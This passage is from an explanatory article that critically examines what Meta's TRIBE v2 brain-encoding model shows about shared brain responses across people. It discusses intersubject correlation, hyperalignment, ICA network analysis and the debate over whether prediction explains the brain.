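| Encoders with random weights | Whether the encoders' own training matters | No |

The last three would need no new scans. Until someone runs them, no one can say how much of the score for films and stories depends on what the encoders have learned about the world.

But simple properties can't explain everything the model gets right. A difference in brightness alone would not produce the four separate areas it finds for still pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters.

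### Features can be useful without being brain-like

Even if TRIBE v2 passed all these checks, its encoders could still work very differently from a brain. A linear map can fit the signal if some combination of features rises and falls with it, and a large enough set of general features will contain many such combinations.

Antonello and Huth (2024) made this argument about language models in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* In their view, the models match brain data because their features are general, not because the brain also constantly predicts the next word. They found that features useful for a wide range of language tasks, such as translation, also tended to predict brain activity well. Some researchers had taken the models' success as evidence that the brain does predict the next word. In one influential study, the models that were better at predicting words were also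 better at predicting brain activity.

Defenders of the original idea can reply that predicting words may be what leads a model, or a brain, to discover general features. We can't tell from brain scores alone which account is right. For TRIBE v2, general features are enough to explain the transfer, since all of its encoders learned features that work for many tasks and none of them learned from brain recordings.

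Complex features aren't always better. *Navigating Brain Language Representations* (2024) reports that simple models based on psychological theory predicted fMRI and eye movements in English and Chinese better than neural language models did. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that a fixed set of numbers for each word predicted responses to *The Little Prince* as well as a language model did.

Feather and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard, the NeuroAI Turing Test, under which a model's internal activity should differ from a brain's no more than one brain's differs from another's. Meta similarly compared TRIBE v2 with individual viewers, but tested only the model's output. The output may be all someone needs to choose a film clip for an experiment, but the stricter standard matters to people who want to learn how the brain works. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The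 Transmitter, 2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided on whether models like this will help with that.

### Other models that transfer

Other models besides TRIBE v2 can also predict responses in new brains. RABBiT does this for speech without any scans of the new listeners. For pictures, *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024) trained one model on data from many people, datasets and scanners. That model needs only a small number of examples to adapt to a new person.

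*Noema* (Adeli, 2026) predicts brain responses to images. It can also fill in missing brain activity or simulate how other regions would respond if the activity in one region changed. Adeli trained it separately on each of two datasets, so the results show what it can do within a study, but they don't show whether it transfers to another.

A model can transfer to new individuals and new kinds of stimuli without pretrained encoders. Wang and colleagues (2025) built a model of the mouse visual cortex that predicts the activity of individual neurons. Its shared core learned from the neural recordings themselves, without a pretrained video model like V-JEPA 2. According to the summary in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), the model transferred to new mice with limited additional training and predicted responses to kinds of stimuli it had not trained on. But Wang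 and colleagues had recordings of tens of thousands of single neurons, while TRIBE v2 learned from only 25 people and from fMRI data, which are much noisier. TRIBE v2 therefore probably needs pretrained encoders far more than the mouse model does.

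## What does the transfer show about shared structure in human brains?

TRIBE v2's success with new people shows that many people share part of the brain's response to films and stories, in roughly the same place in each brain. Earlier studies had found this in people who watched the same film, and TRIBE v2 extends the finding to people who watched different ones. But a match with group averages is weak evidence of how alike two individuals are, and two brains can respond alike without processing a film in the same way.

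### From a good prediction to a shared response

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. TRIBE v2 learned from 25 people how brain activity follows sights, sounds and words.
2. Its predictions match the average responses of 695 other people to other films and stories.
3. What it learned from the 25 would be useless for the others if their brains responded in unrelated ways or in unrelated places.
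4. So part of the response is common to people and lies in roughly the same place in each.

The facts in the first two lines are well supported, with a correlation of about 0.4 for the average response in the Human Connectome Project (HCP). The word "people" in the conclusion is a problem because the evidence concerns averages.

Suppose that, at some point in the cortex, 60% of viewers respond to a film with a signal s and the other 40% respond with its opposite, −s. Their average is 0.6s − 0.4s = 0.2s, which has the same shape as s but is smaller. With 176 viewers and the noise level estimated for HCP, a model that predicted s could still reach a correlation of 0.50 with this average, even though its prediction would be wrong for 40% of the viewers.

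Such a split would be visible in the scores of individual viewers, since two in five would tend to correlate negatively with the group. Group-predictivity, the correlation between one person's scan and the group's average, is therefore better evidence that individuals are alike than TRIBE v2's own score. On HCP the median is about 0.2, so at least half of the viewers had something in common with the rest. Group-predictivity is calculated from the scans alone, without the model. It is also averaged over the cortex, so a viewer could match the group closely in the auditory cortex and hardly at all in the frontal lobe.

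"Roughly the same place" also needs a scale. *RABBiT* gives a spacing of about 2 millimetres for a cortical map with four times as many points as TRIBE v2's, so TRIBE v2's points are about 4 millimetres apart. fMRI signals also spread over neighbouring points, and fitting brains to a template leaves errors. The match could therefore be off by several millimetres with little effect on the score. Meta could measure the precision by comparing the prediction for each point with the measured response 5, 10 and 20 millimetres away. If the score barely fell at 10 millimetres, the result would show only that people's brains agree to within about a centimetre.

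### People watching the same film

In 2004, Uri Hasson and colleagues scanned five people's brains while they watched half an hour of the western *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. The viewers had no task and could look wherever they liked. The researchers aligned the brains to a common template. Then, for every pair of viewers, they correlated the signal over time at each point in one viewer's cortex with the signal at the same point in the other's. Activity in about 30% of the cortex rose and fell together across viewers, including in areas well beyond those that handle basic sight and sound.

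This measure is now called intersubject correlation. It needs no model of the film, because it uses one viewer's brain activity to predict another's, but it doesn't show what in the film caused a response. To find out, Hasson and colleagues looked up which scenes came just before the peaks in a given area's signal. For the face area, these were mostly close-ups of faces.

The simple model used earlier for HCP shows how small the agreement between two people can be. With v again as the variance of everything else in a scan relative to the shared response, the expected correlation between two viewers is:

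1 / (1 + v)

With the estimated v of 21, this is 0.045. Researchers can detect such weak agreement only by combining many time points and many viewers.

The amount of agreement also depends heavily on what people watch. In 2008, Hasson and colleagues compared four kinds of material:

| What people watched | Share of the cortex with similar responses |
|---|---|
| An episode of *Alfred Hitchcock Presents* | 65% |
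| *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* | 45% |
| An episode of *Curb Your Enthusiasm* | 18% |
| Unedited video of a New York park | Under 5% |

(The share depends on the number of viewers and on the statistical threshold, which may be why the western scored higher here than in 2004.)

How similar people's brain activity is depends partly on what they watch. Viewers' brains respond far more alike to a Hitchcock episode than to fixed-camera footage of a park. The episode directs their eyes and expectations from one moment to the next, while the park footage leaves them free to watch a dog, a musician or nothing in particular. TRIBE v2's held-out data consist of films, film clips and narrated stories, most of them made to hold an audience's attention. On unedited video, the model would probably have much less of a common response to predict.

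### Patterns that match only after realignment

Intersubject correlation compares brains point by point, so it misses anything that two people have in common but in slightly different places. Take the invented viewers Ana and Ben again, and two neighbouring points in the cortex:

| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, seeing a face | 1 | 0 |
| Ana, seeing a tool | 0 | 1 |
| Ben, seeing a face | 0 | 1 |
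| Ben, seeing a tool | 1 | 0 |
| Average, seeing a face | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average, seeing a tool | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Faces and tools can be told apart perfectly from either Ana's or Ben's brain activity, but not at all from the average of the two. A model that predicted 0.5 everywhere would match that average exactly and be wrong about both people.

James Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment for such cases in 2011. It works in four steps:

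1. Ana and Ben watch the same film. At each moment t, the activity across, say, 1,000 voxels forms a list of 1,000 numbers. The researchers treat this list as a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and call it aₜ for Ana and bₜ for Ben.
2. They look for the rotation R that brings Ben's points as close as possible to Ana's at the same moments, by minimising Σₜ ‖aₜ − R bₜ‖². (Mirror images are allowed too.) In the example, R swaps Ben's two points.
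3. They average the aligned patterns, align the next person to that average, and continue until everyone is in one common space.
4. They keep the rotations fixed and test them on recordings that played no part in finding them.

A rotation mixes voxels but leaves the distances between Ben's patterns unchanged. If his brain responds the same way to two scenes, no rotation can make those responses differ. Good alignment on new data is therefore evidence that scenes which evoke similar patterns in one brain also do so in the other.

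Haxby and colleagues recorded activity in part of the ventral visual stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects, while people watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. They tried to identify which 18 seconds of the film a person was watching by comparing that person's activity with other people's. They succeeded about a third of the time when they matched brains only by anatomy, and about 70% of the time after hyperalignment. Guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time. They then applied the same rotations to data from a separate experiment with still pictures. A classifier trained on other people's aligned scans recognised the category of picture about as well as one trained on the person's own scans.

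So people have more in common than a point-by-point comparison can find, but some of it lies in different places in different brains. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, measured how far this goes. They used scans of people who had each looked at about 10,000 photographs of natural scenes. They divided the activity of the visual cortex into dimensions, which are patterns across voxels that vary independently of one another, and ranked them from the most variable to the least. For the dimension of rank k, they compared persons X and Y with:

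rₖ(X, Y) = Σₖ(X, Y) / √[ Σₖ(X, X) × Σₖ(Y, Y) ]

In this formula, Σₖ(X, Y) is how much the two people's activity along that dimension varies together from picture to picture. The other two terms measure how reliably each person's activity varies when they see the same pictures again. Gauthaman and colleagues calculated all three on pictures they had not used for the alignment.

Within one person, thousands of dimensions of brain activity contained information about the pictures. Many of these dimensions were common to different people, but the finer ones matched only after hyperalignment. In a frontal region used for comparison, the match between people was far less reliable.

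*Align, Then Adapt* (2025), on reconstructing pictures from brain activity, also treats each brain as an instance of a "common brain", but finds that fMRI signals from different people don't line up by themselves. The link between a person's voxels and the common space has to come from that person's own data.

TRIBE v2 has no such data for a new person and relies on anatomy alone, so its zero-shot success doesn't show how much the fine patterns differ between people.

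### Different people, different films

Intersubject correlation, hyperalignment and TRIBE v2 answer different questions:

| Method | Must people share a film or story? | Does it need scans of the new person? | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersubject correlation | Yes | Yes | People respond to this film alike, at the same points |
| Hyperalignment, as first published | Yes | Yes | People have the same fine patterns, possibly at different points |
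| TRIBE v2 | No | Only to check the prediction | What held for some people and films also holds for the average of other people watching other films |

The transfer adds to what intersubject correlation shows. A high correlation during *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* could depend on something peculiar to that film, but TRIBE v2 can't reuse the time course of a film it has never processed. To predict the average response to a new film, it must have learned more general links, such as which brain areas become active when someone speaks or a face appears. These links must also hold across different people, scanners and laboratories.

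Methods that came before Meta's model also related brains without shared material. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) cites two earlier papers with "without shared stimuli" in their titles, one on converting neural codes between individuals and sites and one on transforming one brain's activity into another's. It also cites an application of hyperalignment to resting-state data, which researchers record while people lie in the scanner without watching or hearing anything in particular. The contrast that d'Ascoli and colleagues draw with hyperalignment is therefore fair for the 2011 version but not for everything that followed. TRIBE v2 is still distinctive because it needs no scans of the new person and covers films, sounds and speech across the whole cortex.

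The link that TRIBE v2 learned may be general without being deep. Nobody has measured how much of its score comes from loudness, cuts and pauses, so some of the shared structure it found may be as basic as an auditory cortex that responds to sound.

### Same response, different workings

Two people watching the same film respond alike partly because they receive the same input, so a correlation between their responses, however high, doesn't show that their brains work in the same way. Similarly, a mercury thermometer and an electronic one agree when they are in the same room because the room's temperature drives both, even though one uses a liquid that expands and the other a circuit whose resistance changes.

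Experiments can help separate input from processing by changing one and holding the other constant. In 2011, Yulia Lerner and colleagues played people a seven-minute story in its original form, with its paragraphs, sentences or words in scrambled order, and backwards. Early auditory areas responded similarly across listeners to every version, including the backwards one. Areas in the parietal and frontal lobes responded similarly only when listeners heard whole paragraphs or the intact story. The scrambled versions contained the same words, so the similarity in parietal and frontal areas must depend on how listeners put the words together over time.

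Yaara Yeshurun and colleagues (2017) did the reverse in their Narratives experiment. They played the same recording to two groups of listeners who expected different things of a married couple. In several higher-level brain areas, listeners who shared an interpretation responded more alike than listeners who didn't. Intersubject correlation can therefore detect differences in understanding.

Both experiments, and the finding that Russian and English speakers respond alike to the same story, suggest that people share more than their input. TRIBE v2's own results don't yet add to this evidence, but they could. The Narratives collection contains scrambled versions of one story, so researchers could check whether scrambling changes the model's predicted response in the frontal lobe the way it changes listeners' responses.

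*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) avoids some of the problem by comparing regions within a brain. It gives each region of the visual cortex a profile, which records how closely the region's activity patterns correspond to those of every other region. The profiles were highly consistent across people and differed between regions. They also resembled the brain's physical wiring, which other researchers had measured in 1,065 people, although for individual regions the resemblance was above chance in only six. Researchers can measure wiring without showing anyone a film, so a common film can't explain why it is similar across people. The paper proposes using such profiles to test AI models, which would have to reproduce the relations between regions as well as the activity in each one.

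### Five components and five networks

d'Ascoli and colleagues also looked for shared structure inside the model. They took the unseen-subject layer, the table of weights that turns the model's features into activity in the average cortex, and applied independent component analysis (ICA) to it. ICA looks for a small number of patterns that, mixed in different proportions, come close to reproducing the whole table. It chooses them to be as statistically independent of one another as possible. Here each pattern is a map of the cortex.

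They then compared these maps with others from NeuroSynth, a tool that combines the results of many published brain studies. Given a keyword such as "language", it produces a map of the places that studies using the word tend to report. Each ICA component had a high correlation with one of five such maps:

- the primary auditory cortex
- the language network
- the area that responds to motion
- the default mode network, which is involved in following a story
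- the visual system

The paper presents this as a sign that the model learned interpretable representations, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers set the software to return exactly five components, and they note in the methods section that ICA doesn't rank them. The phrase "the top five components" wrongly suggests that these came first in a longer ranking. The researchers compared them with exactly five NeuroSynth maps, and don't say how they chose the keywords or whether they did so before seeing the components.

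If the keywords were fixed in advance and each component's best match were random, the probability of five different matches would be:

5! / 5⁵ = 120 / 3,125 ≈ 3.8%

That would be mildly impressive, but five different matches are more likely than this calculation implies, because ICA favours components that differ from one another and the five keywords refer to largely separate parts of the brain. If the researchers picked the keywords after seeing the components, the calculation doesn't apply. Extracting 10 or 20 components and comparing each with every map in NeuroSynth would be a much harder test. The paper also doesn't report how much of the table the five components account for, so the rest could contain a lot of structure that matches no known network.

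These networks also appear when people aren't watching films. Damoiseaux and colleagues (2006), whom the paper cites for them, found consistent networks in healthy people resting in the scanner. Activity in the regions of such a network tends to rise and fall together whatever the person is doing, so almost any model that fits brain recordings well should contain something similar. Meta could check this by running the same analysis on its linear baseline or directly on the average scans. If the five networks appeared there too, they would be a property of the data rather than something specific to the transformer.

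The NeuroSynth maps summarise studies of a great many people, while the table of weights comes from 25, so their resemblance suggests that the large networks lie in about the same places in both groups. It doesn't show whether they lie in the same places in each of the 25 people, because the table describes their average. Repeating the analysis on the 25 personal maps would show that. In another analysis, d'Ascoli and colleagues report "subtle but meaningful differences" between four participants in where the brain combines pictures, sound and words.

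*RABBiT* includes a similar but better-controlled analysis. Its model learns a set of numbers for each brain region that determines which parts of the speech the region uses. Moussa and Toneva started from the primary auditory cortex and repeatedly moved to the remaining region with the most similar numbers. In the left hemisphere, the resulting path through nine regions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the order in which the brain is thought to process speech, from sound towards language. In the right hemisphere, the correlation was 0.92. To see how surprising these results were, they tried all 362,880 ways of assigning the nine sets of numbers to the regions. Only 0.11% of the assignments gave an order at least as good in the left hemisphere, and 0.36% did in the right. However, the data came from just six people watching *Friends*.

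### Does predicting the brain explain it?

Suppose TRIBE v2 predicted the common response perfectly. Neuroscientists disagree about how much they would then have learned about the brain.

d'Ascoli and colleagues make the case for such models by pointing to the state of their field. One group of researchers studies motion, another faces and another written words, each with its own experiments and its own model. This has produced precise findings that are hard to combine. A single model that covers all of them can reveal whether the findings fit together and suggest which experiment to do next. The paper compares this to structural biology, where AI models now predict the shapes of proteins. The comparison is apt in a way that may not help their case, since a model can predict a protein's final shape without explaining the physical steps by which it folds.

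Other researchers value the models as research tools. In IBM Think's *The brain in the machine*, Takuya Ito of IBM Research likens them to a new imaging technology and says they offer a faster way to generate hypotheses, which still need testing in the laboratory. His colleague Stanislaw Wozniak sees them as a way to find patterns in large amounts of data.

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, rejects the larger claim in the same article. Large AI models may be useful, he says, but "by construction, they cannot advance our understanding of the brain", because to understand something is to explain it. Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania calls it a central misconception to confuse an AI system's ability to predict with an ability to understand. (The title of Kording's October 2026 essay *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists* refers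 to quietism, the philosophical position that some questions are better set aside than answered.)

Part of the objection is that TRIBE v2 is itself hard to understand. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* questions whether models with so many parameters can be described briefly. It gives the example of using Newton's laws to explain to a nephew why pulling in his arms and legs makes him spin faster on a chair. There may be no comparably simple explanation for the hundreds of millions of weights in TRIBE v2.

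Friston's "cannot" is too strong, because predictions can rule out explanations. If a model that received only the loudness of a story predicted some area as well as TRIBE v2 does, we wouldn't need word meanings to explain the predictable part of that area's response. Learning this requires comparing at least two models based on different ideas about what the brain does.

Even two models may not be enough if they make the same predictions. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) cites several studies in which models with similar scores differed in their underlying structure. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte of Columbia University describes a way around this in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). People and models are nearly always right about ordinary pictures of handwritten digits, so those pictures can't show which model works more like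 a person. Researchers therefore use AI to design pictures that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. They then show people these pictures and check which model's answers are closer to the people's.

The same approach would work for brain responses. Researchers could search for short clips on which TRIBE v2 and its linear baseline disagree most, much as Bladon and Bent searched for the best picture for each brain area. A few hours of scanning would show which model was right. If the transformer predicted the responses better, the researchers would know that the brain combines features in some way that addition can't reproduce, and they could use the clips to study it.

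Toneva, one of the two researchers behind RABBiT, takes a middle position in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026). She accepts that nobody built these systems to explain the brain, but thinks researchers can learn from them as biologists learn from fruit flies or mice, by changing something and observing the effect. Removing part of TRIBE v2 is much easier than removing part of a person's brain. But researchers would still need to confirm in a brain any effect they find in the model, which is harder when the two may work differently.

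Some researchers also object to studying the brain without a body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the brain receives information only through the sense organs and affects the world only through muscles, so how it works depends on the body's properties. How an animal moves also determines what it senses next. Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, along with whether models that predict brain activity can explain it. The Transmitter reported that by then several teams were betting tens of millions of dollars on models trained on large amounts of brain data.

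The objection applies to TRIBE v2 even when people only watch films. Viewers choose where to look, and two people who look at different corners of the same frame receive different input. TRIBE v2 receives the whole frame and no information about anyone's gaze, so it works best when viewers' eyes follow the same path, as they tend to in a tightly edited scene. In everyday life, people also choose where to go and whom to listen to, and a prediction of the average response to a given film leaves out all of these choices.
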